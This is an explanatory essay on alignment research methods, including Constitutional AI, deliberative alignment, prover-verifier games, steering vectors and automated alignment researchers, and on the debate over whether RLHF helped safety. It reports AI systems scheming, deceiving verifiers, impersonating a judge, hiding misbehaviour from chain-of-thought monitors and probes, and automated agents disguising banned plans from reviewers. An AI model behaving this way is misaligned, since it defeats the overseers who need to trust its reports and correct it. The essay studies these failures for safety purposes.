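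Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models, and it almost never evaded a question. The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal, but the RLHF models had learned from workers whose older instructions probably rewarded evasion. Human labellers with better instructions might have closed part of the gap. Still, rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

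With too much training, the method produced a model that scolded people or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. Repeated rewriting made answers less harmful but less helpful, as measured by reward models. The written critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

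Constitutional AI carries out one part of recursive reward modeling, since a model trained with RLHF helps to supervise its successor. But in Leike and colleagues' proposal, assistants advise a person who makes the choice, while in Constitutional AI the feedback model chooses and no person looks at the individual comparisons about harm. Leike and colleagues also wanted to supervise work that people could not judge, whereas Constitutional AI mainly saves labour, because crowdworkers can usually recognise a harmful answer.

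Bai and colleagues call their method an extreme form of scaled supervision. They say it could suit more powerful systems if the supervisor stays aligned and becomes more capable along with the model it supervises. Their experiments could not test either condition on harms that people would fail to recognise.

Ngo thinks RLHF engineering displaced the oversight research it was meant to prepare for. As an example, Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, yet the language-model papers all added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Constitutional AI also added reinforcement learning in its second stage, but it put AI supervision into the training of a general assistant. This weakens Ngo's complaint if it is extended beyond OpenAI.

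### Teaching a model the rules

A model trained with Constitutional AI learns the principles only indirectly, from examples and scores. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's detailed policy for one category, such as self-harm, is 5,000–10,000 tokens long, so including every policy in every conversation would be impractical.

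The researchers gave a reasoning model the relevant policy with each prompt and told it to cite the policy in its chain of thought. A judge model, which also had the policy, scored each result several times, and the researchers used the lowest score because any single reading might overlook a problem. If each reading independently has a 30% chance of missing a fault, three readings will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a good answer, three readings will reject about 14% of good answers.

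They then deleted the policies from the prompts and trained the model on the best results, so it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. For o1 and o3-mini, they added a round of reinforcement learning in which the judge scored the answers. No person labelled any of the answers. Guan and colleagues argue that fewer people will be qualified to label them as models improve, which is also the usual argument for scalable oversight.

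| Test (1 is best) | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the most effective jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Avoiding violations on difficult requests from real users | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Translating or analysing objectionable text that the user supplied | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Following the style rules for replies about self-harm | 0.04 | 0.92 |

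These figures overstate what the method did by itself, because o1 can reason before answering and GPT-4o cannot. OpenAI had also changed its rules for self-harm replies, so it was grading GPT-4o on a style it had never learned. In a cleaner test, on a variant of the smaller o1-mini, safety data in either stage helped, and using it in both helped most. But the safety training also made that model refuse more harmless requests.

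OpenAI later tried the method on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing something else. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. After the models learned rules against this, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognising tests, the same problem that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score hard to interpret.

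### Answers that a weaker model can check

Deliberative alignment helps a judge that knows the rules, but a judge may also need an answer it can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), including Leike, studied this on school mathematics problems as part of OpenAI's Superalignment team, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A model trained only to get the right answer became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

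Their remedy uses a strong model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then takes either a "helpful" role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, which rewards incorrect solutions that convince it. A helpful prover earns more for a correct solution that the verifier rates 0.2 than for an incorrect one rated 0.9, and more still for a correct one rated 0.8. The next verifier trains on solutions, including deceptive ones, from all earlier rounds.

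Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover solved more problems, and human checkers judged its solutions more accurately. The checkers had no part in the training, so making solutions clear to a small model had also made them clearer to people. This was encouraging because a small model can check far more work than people can.

The method has two drawbacks. The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The training also produced a sneaky prover whose mistakes became subtler and harder for people to catch. A developer would not release a model in the sneaky role, but training it means deliberately teaching a model to deceive.

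The verifier also relied on known correct answers, as did the prover's rewards. Kirchner and colleagues left problems without such answers to later work, and developers most need help with those problems.

### Model graders

A program can check the answer to a school mathematics problem. Developers can have another language model grade qualities that a program cannot check, such as the tact of a refusal or the fairness of a research summary. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that influence the reward.

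These graders have the weaknesses of any other judge. In the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, a model learned to impersonate its judge when no critic was there to object. OpenAI published guidelines that address part of this problem on 29 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment and using both AI agents and people to clean the training data. These penalties work only on exploits that the grader notices.

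### Steering a model while it learns

Interpretability researchers have tried to influence training without a grader. In 2025, researchers introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Lambert describes how they can produce one automatically from contrasting replies, which an AI system generates from a written description of the trait. Researchers can subtract the vector from a finished model that has developed an unwanted trait. Less intuitively, they can add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, a method called preventative steering.

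Suppose a model's activity along the sycophancy direction is normally 1, and a new set of training data contains flattering answers that the model would produce if the activity were 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activity reaches 3, and the model stays sycophantic. If the researchers add a vector that raises the activity by 2 during training, it is already at 3, so training doesn't need to change the weights in that direction. When the researchers remove the vector, the activity returns to 1. Adding too little leaves some of the trait for the model to learn, and adding too much could push the weights the other way.

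In the 2025 experiments on small open models, both ways of steering reduced evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also lowered its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preventative steering lowered them little or not at all, presumably because the model was no longer being steered when it took the test.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced the same year, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. If $u$ is a direction of length one, each training step replaces the activity $h$ with

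$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. During training, the model has to fit the data without the first component. The researchers stop removing the direction once training ends.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for directions that seemed related to the bad behaviour and removed them during training. This made misaligned answers up to ten times rarer, with little loss of performance on the narrow task and no change to the training data. Someone still has to recognise which directions are harmful, and the model could still learn the behaviour if they miss or mislabel one.

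Neither technique rewards the model for scoring low on a detector. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in 2026 and used internal features as the reward. They trained probes to flag claims that looked false from the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing those claims. The resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate and did about as well as before on standard tests. It also used the probes while answering, so training alone may account for only part of the improvement.

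A reward of this kind could apply to work that a human or AI judge cannot check, because it uses the model's internal representations. If it worked reliably, it would partly answer ARC's question about latent knowledge.

### Whether a detector survives training

Amodei warned against rewarding production models based on readings of their internals. A model can lower its reading on a deception probe by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the probe misses, and if the reward depends only on the probe, it is the same in both cases.

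Suppose a model gives 20 deceptive answers in every 100, and a probe catches 18 of them. The developer trains against the probe until it catches none. Perhaps 12 of the 18 answers have become honest, and the other 6 are still deceptive but the probe can no longer detect them. Including the 2 that the probe originally missed, the model now gives 8 deceptive answers instead of 20. But the probe catches none of those 8, so the developer can't tell this outcome from complete success.

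Supporters of training on internal signals can reply that every reward is a proxy, and that a reading of the model's internal uncertainty may be a better proxy than the opinion of an easily fooled judge. They can also keep other detectors out of training and use them to check the result. As a further safeguard, they can take the reading from a frozen copy of the original network as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model then cannot lower the reading by changing its own internals, although it might still find wording that makes the copy give a false reading.

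Steering and ablation should put less pressure on the model to evade the detector, since they do not reward a low reading. With ablation, training can still lead the model to represent the same concept in another direction if the data reward using it. Preventative steering makes this less likely because the added vector already supplies what the data reward. These are arguments about incentives, so a developer would still have to retest the detector after training.

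The best evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which is easier to study than their activations. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for visible plans to misbehave can teach it to leave the plans out and misbehave anyway. Guan and colleagues had already hidden the chain of thought from their judge during reinforcement learning, to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. But they did show it to the judge when using the judge to choose examples for the first stage of training. Because the model learned from those examples to cite policy, a chain of thought that cites the rules is weaker evidence that the model is following them.

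OpenAI later found that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. It investigated and presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with the analysis. The episode suggests that limited exposure may do little harm, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of deliberate, prolonged training against a monitor.

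OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, The Indian Express reports. They also recommend penalising models that exploit their tests. A grader following both recommendations would penalise a model's actions without seeing its reasoning. Some risk remains, because a model that learns to make its actions look innocent might also start writing more innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, that it measures during training and before release how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour.

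No comparable rule has emerged for internal features. A sensible rule might distinguish minor faults, such as an occasional invented citation, from scheming. Developers can accept losing a hallucination probe if training on it halves hallucinations, since people can check facts in other ways. They have few other ways to detect a model that deliberately behaves well only when observed, so they would lose more by training on a probe for scheming.

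### Automating the research

Leike hoped that AI systems would eventually do this research themselves. In August 2022 he, Schulman and Jeff Wu set out OpenAI's approach in three steps: train models with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate, and train them to do alignment research. People would need only one system capable and trustworthy enough to do the research, instead of having to solve alignment for every future system. They could then check its work, which Leike expected to be easier than doing it. The three researchers acknowledged that even the least capable system useful for the job might be dangerous if misaligned. A year later, the Superalignment team made building an automated researcher its main goal.

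Some of the first substantial tests came from Anthropic in 2026. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes models, with little human help, to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented similar agents as a way for alignment research to keep up with increasingly capable models.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Kirchner had previously worked on the prover–verifier games at OpenAI. The team chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, and for each picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it clearly.

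Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

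Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of the scores across them, which discourages neglecting any benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives a mean of 40%, but closing 80% on one and none on the other gives zero.

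The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them did better than the original model in nearly all test conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. The agents mostly adapted existing ideas. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as earlier researchers had done.

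For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

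Unlike the agents, the people could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 measurements, compared with about four human ideas for each failure. If every method really closed 50% of the gap and the measurements had a typical error of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 63% on average, and the best of four about 55%. Luck of that size could not explain the result on deception, but it could decide a closer comparison. The agents' clearest advantage is cost, at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 paid to the researchers.

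The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but their tests could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error. But if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

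Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from its reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, though the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment came closer to the situation Leike had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet had optimised for that audit, so the scores may exaggerate how close the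 two models were in other situations.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They add that better-resourced researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. Failures that nobody has noticed have no benchmark, so an agent has no score to improve, and studying failures that appear only after days of work would take far longer than 30 minutes of training.

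They chose these ten failures partly because a benchmark can test whether a fix has worked. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where people would have to judge the agents' research and might miss its mistakes. Leike's plan requires automated researchers to make progress on these harder-to-judge problems too, so it still depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research with whatever help they have.

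## What counted as alignment work before and after

Leike's plan works only if people can recognise good alignment research, but researchers do not agree on what alignment research is. The definition also determines whether someone who left RLHF for interpretability in 2021 was giving up alignment work or taking it up.

### Definitions in use

The most practical definition of alignment covers anything that makes current models do what people want. OpenAI used the word this way when it described InstructGPT as alignment research applied to its product. This definition makes most sense if AI improves gradually, because developers can then learn from each model's faults before they build the next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Leike, who expects safeguards to develop step by step along with the models. The article also describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety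 job because he thought current strategies would be enough.

Other researchers reserve the word "alignment" for problems they expect only in much more capable systems. *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only work on aligning superintelligence. Its short list includes ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably a new organisation called Sequent. It leaves out evaluations, policy and control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do), though it says research on understanding misalignment might partly count. A critic who replied asked why ARC's speculative research should qualify when interpretability research built on existing tools does not. The critic added that people who make released models more honest also learn about scalable oversight.

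The two definitions can give opposite impressions of the field. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about future ones.

One definition of alignment work is based on effects, and counts research that helps safety more than it helps capabilities. According to Richard Ngo in *What just happened?*, this criterion began as a background consideration and became central once researchers started justifying projects by their expected consequences. To apply it, someone has to estimate both effects and guess what would have happened without the project.

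The loosest definition covers any research by people with safety motives. Few researchers defend it openly, but Ngo thinks the field drifted towards it by accepting almost any argument such people gave for their projects. A comment on *Defining alignment research* proposes a stricter version, based on what the researcher is trying to do. Under this version, someone who studies neural networks out of curiosity, without trying to build or align human-level AI, is doing "basic science".

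Christiano's own test is different again. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he rejects "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and asks for an argument that a project helps with an important failure. He names four kinds of work that he thinks qualify:

- making models reliable where even rare failures matter, or where developers cannot train on the real situation;
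- getting correct answers on questions that human judges cannot easily check;
- fixing clear cases in which a model knows something and does not report it, or knows what people want and does something else;
- producing small, controlled examples of dangerous behaviour, so that researchers can study it.

This test concerns the reasons for a project and not its results, so a project can pass and still do harm.

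Christiano's older phrase "prosaic AI alignment" may have blurred the boundaries of alignment work. His 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, which Morgan S (2026) reprints and discusses in *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, is about a human-level AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily make the problem easier. But as Ngo points out, readers can also take the phrase to mean prosaic work on aligning AI. Read that way, it seems to endorse ordinary product engineering, which is nearly the opposite of Christiano's point.

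### Four test cases

| Case | Improves current models | Aims at more capable systems | Helps safety more than capabilities | Safety motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes | As a first step | Disputed | Several leading contributors |
| WebGPT | Yes | Weakly | Doubtful | Several of the team |
| A sparse autoencoder paper | Not by itself | Yes | Probably, if the tool proves useful | Usually |
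| An automated alignment researcher | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, among its developers |

Christiano defends early RLHF by arguing that researchers could not work productively on harder problems, or persuade others that those problems were real, until they had built the basic solution. By that argument, InstructGPT counts as alignment work, but a later paper that only raised a model's preference scores would need a different justification.

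WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, is the hardest case to classify. Schulman had argued that looking things up would make it more honest. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives the wrong year. If the model had learned the right year, alignment research should fix the error. If it hadn't, a search supplies the missing knowledge, which makes the model more accurate but no more honest. Christiano says that fixing "obvious untruths" is worthwhile if they are clearly alignment problems, and many of the errors that a search corrects are not.

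WebGPT also became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of its code. WebGPT therefore looks bad if alignment work is defined by its effects, although its developers could not have known in 2021 how popular ChatGPT would be. It easily counts as alignment work under the definition by motives, because several people on its team cared about alignment. Of the four cases, it is the best reason not to define alignment work by motives.

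Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into features without changing how the model behaves, and research on them usually gives a company little it can sell. The work therefore does little harm on the definition by effects, but it must also do some good to count as alignment work. Experiments in which simple probes did about as well as autoencoders put that in doubt. Ngo praises Olah's early work on circuits and in-context learning because it tried to explain networks, but says he does not extend the praise to research on sparse autoencoders. *Defining alignment research* similarly distinguishes engineering, which tries to make things work, from science, which tries to understand how they work.

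The automated alignment researchers in Anthropic's 2026 study reduced sycophancy and deception in small models, so their work counts as alignment research under the most practical definition. Their effect on capabilities is much less clear. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, and an agent that can do it could probably do other machine-learning research too. Ngo argues that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might easily have invented reasoning models along the way. Defining alignment work by the researcher's motives is also awkward here, because the researcher is an agent whose motives are part of what people want to check.

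### How much RLHF sped up AI

Whether InstructGPT helped safety more than capabilities depends partly on how much RLHF accelerated the field. Habryka and Christiano argued about this in January 2023 in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

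Christiano at first thought an effect of $10 billion on investment was unreasonable. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have noticed their mistake by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every event in AI had effects as large as Habryka claimed, they would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this objection. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because their variances add up rather than their effects ($100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$).

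Habryka and Christiano were measuring against different totals. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200–500 billion. Against that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that estimate. He guessed that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate of the speedup from ChatGPT's release was one to four weeks.

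Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building human-level AI, and counted each dollar as worth three to five ordinary ones. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that factor gives roughly three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse, which an investment figure does not measure.

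Christiano estimates the effect of his own work separately, in a footnote he added later. He guesses "wildly" that his RLHF and language-model research from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He places himself among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten. Nobody has a good way to check these guesses.

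### Supervised training or RLHF

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised training on good conversations instead of RLHF. He pointed to two models that OpenAI offered to developers, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. The side-by-side comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved.

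Habryka replied that good example conversations would be much harder to produce and would give developers less control over what the model said about controversial subjects. A few weeks later he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought its erratic behaviour made it commercially unviable. If Gwern was right, Sydney was evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be commercially viable.

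Both comparisons have confounding factors. According to a commenter who cited OpenAI's list of models, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. That comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds when both models have already learned from human ratings, and provides little evidence about doing without human feedback. The two models may also have had different pretraining data. The Bing case depends on a guess about another company's methods, and ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot differed in other ways.

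Ngo also cites the InstructGPT result, in which labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model. He says OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model with supervised training, but it was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, so the result does not show that RLHF beats supervised training by anything close to that margin. Ngo acknowledges Beth Barnes's separate objection that the result probably overstates the improvement because OpenAI had trained the smaller model on labellers' preferences.

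### "This next thing never came"

Ngo's August 2026 essay discusses both RLHF's effect on investment and the better oversight that RLHF was meant to lead to. He writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". In his account, Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI instead of designing principled ways for people to verify what AI does. He cites Constitutional AI, followed by model-written evaluations and attacks that models helped devise. He now doubts that Anthropic can reliably track whether its current models are deceiving it.

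The claim is too strong as a description of research. Since 2020, researchers have built critics that help people find bugs, trained models to write solutions that people can check, and used debate to train a model on mathematics. The claim fits production training better, where AI now does much of the grading and nobody has publicly shown that people can verify the results on hard tasks. Ngo expects scalable oversight to make this worse. He thinks it will work well enough to produce training data for tasks no program can grade, but not well enough to oversee much more capable models.

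He concludes that "alignment research" has become too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry, though he still thinks the alignment problem is real. He thinks this happened because arguments about consequences leave too much freedom. The future could go many ways, so someone who wants to do a project can usually find a future in which it helps.

Ngo's main example is the argument from "overhangs". An overhang is unused potential, such as cheap chips or untried techniques, that could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano argued in 2023 that avoiding RLHF would slow progress for a while and then make it faster and more abrupt. Ngo replies that people have made the same case for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up every input, nothing will be left to limit progress. Some of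 the same researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly without more chips, through better software, in which case early progress would have brought the danger closer.

Ngo also doubts researchers' sincerity. He says those at all three leading companies argued that language models were safer than systems built on reinforcement learning, then added reinforcement learning to language models. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A researcher could consistently accept RLHF and still fear agents that learn everything by trial and error.

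He argues that people who say they want one thing and keep producing its opposite should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world.

### Marks's reply

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments on *What just happened?* that he would have made the same choices Christiano did. He wanted to know whether those choices had made things worse, because if they had, he thought he should change his own career.

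He thinks researchers have to try simple methods first. Without an RLHF baseline, nobody could tell whether debate worked because of the debate or only because people had labelled some data. In Google DeepMind's experiment, for example, it took a comparison with an ordinary AI judge to show that debate had added just two points to peak accuracy. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he would rather people studied debate for the many interesting things they might learn from it.

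Marks also argues that useful alignment research will almost inevitably help companies sell AI. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and he expects solutions to deeper problems to improve models' behavior in ordinary use too. A commercial benefit therefore doesn't prove that a project was capabilities research. But if he is right, the definition by effects excludes a project only when the commercial gain outweighs the safety gain, so applying it requires measuring both.

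Marks mainly objects that Ngo counted the costs and assumed the benefits were close to zero. He argues that the present could be worse, since current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, write out reasoning that people can read, and are useful on tasks with no clear score, such as investigating an incident. He thinks building AI from language models probably contributed to all of these. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck.

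Marks and Ngo discuss the plan of using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Marks says the plan requires each generation to be useful enough for that work without sabotaging it or taking over. Ngo considers the absence of a takeover a poor measure of success, because developers can't reliably tell how close they are to one and could believe the plan was working until it failed. He would ask instead whether a model gains more power for itself than people gain from using it.

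Marks's best analogy for his own position is an engineer who improves a weapon's targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army fight. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it to a movement trying to prevent a war. If the movement produces targeting so good that it attracts huge investment in weapons, and targeting becomes the normal career for its members, the movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who wanted to build weapons anyway.

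### What neither side can establish

Despite the essay's tone, the two agree that the line between alignment and capabilities does not mark a real division in the research, and that much alignment work has made AI more commercially valuable. Marks also concedes that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. He adds that when alignment work improves a company's products, the company can often move staff with no particular interest in safety onto it, which weakens the case for safety researchers doing it. He still wants many safety researchers to gain experience with it.

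Settling the rest would require knowing what would have happened otherwise. When would a company with no safety researchers have developed RLHF? Would it have built chatbots, or kept training agents in simulated worlds as DeepMind was doing in 2018? What would Christiano and Irving have discovered if they had spent their RLHF years on other work? Ngo says he does not think anyone can reliably answer questions like these. Marks wants a more careful analysis of the benefits but is not sure how to do one.

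One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. The reply was that most research matters because it happens sooner or in a different way. This applies to the harm it does as well as the benefit.

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a participant who posts as Raemon explained why earlier progress might not help. If RLHF brought everything forward by four weeks, companies would notice obvious misalignment four weeks earlier, but dangerous systems would also arrive four weeks earlier, so companies would have no extra time between the two. Researchers would have lost four weeks to work on problems that companies do not yet see. Another participant objected that companies start fixing a problem long before governments would agree to pause for it, so there might not be enough time to solve even obvious problems.

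Restraint is even harder to assess because it leaves little to examine. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague had several ideas for getting better results from language models, including letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of them because they would have advanced capabilities. Kulveit says the group received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money in those years.

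The argument over terms continued that autumn. On 7 October 2026, a commenter linked to Ngo's essay in the discussion of a post called *"Alignment Engineering" vs. "Misalignment Science"*. These separate names would let people say whether they were trying to make a model behave or to find out why it misbehaves. They would not settle Ngo's dispute with Marks, who thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which scientific insights are real.
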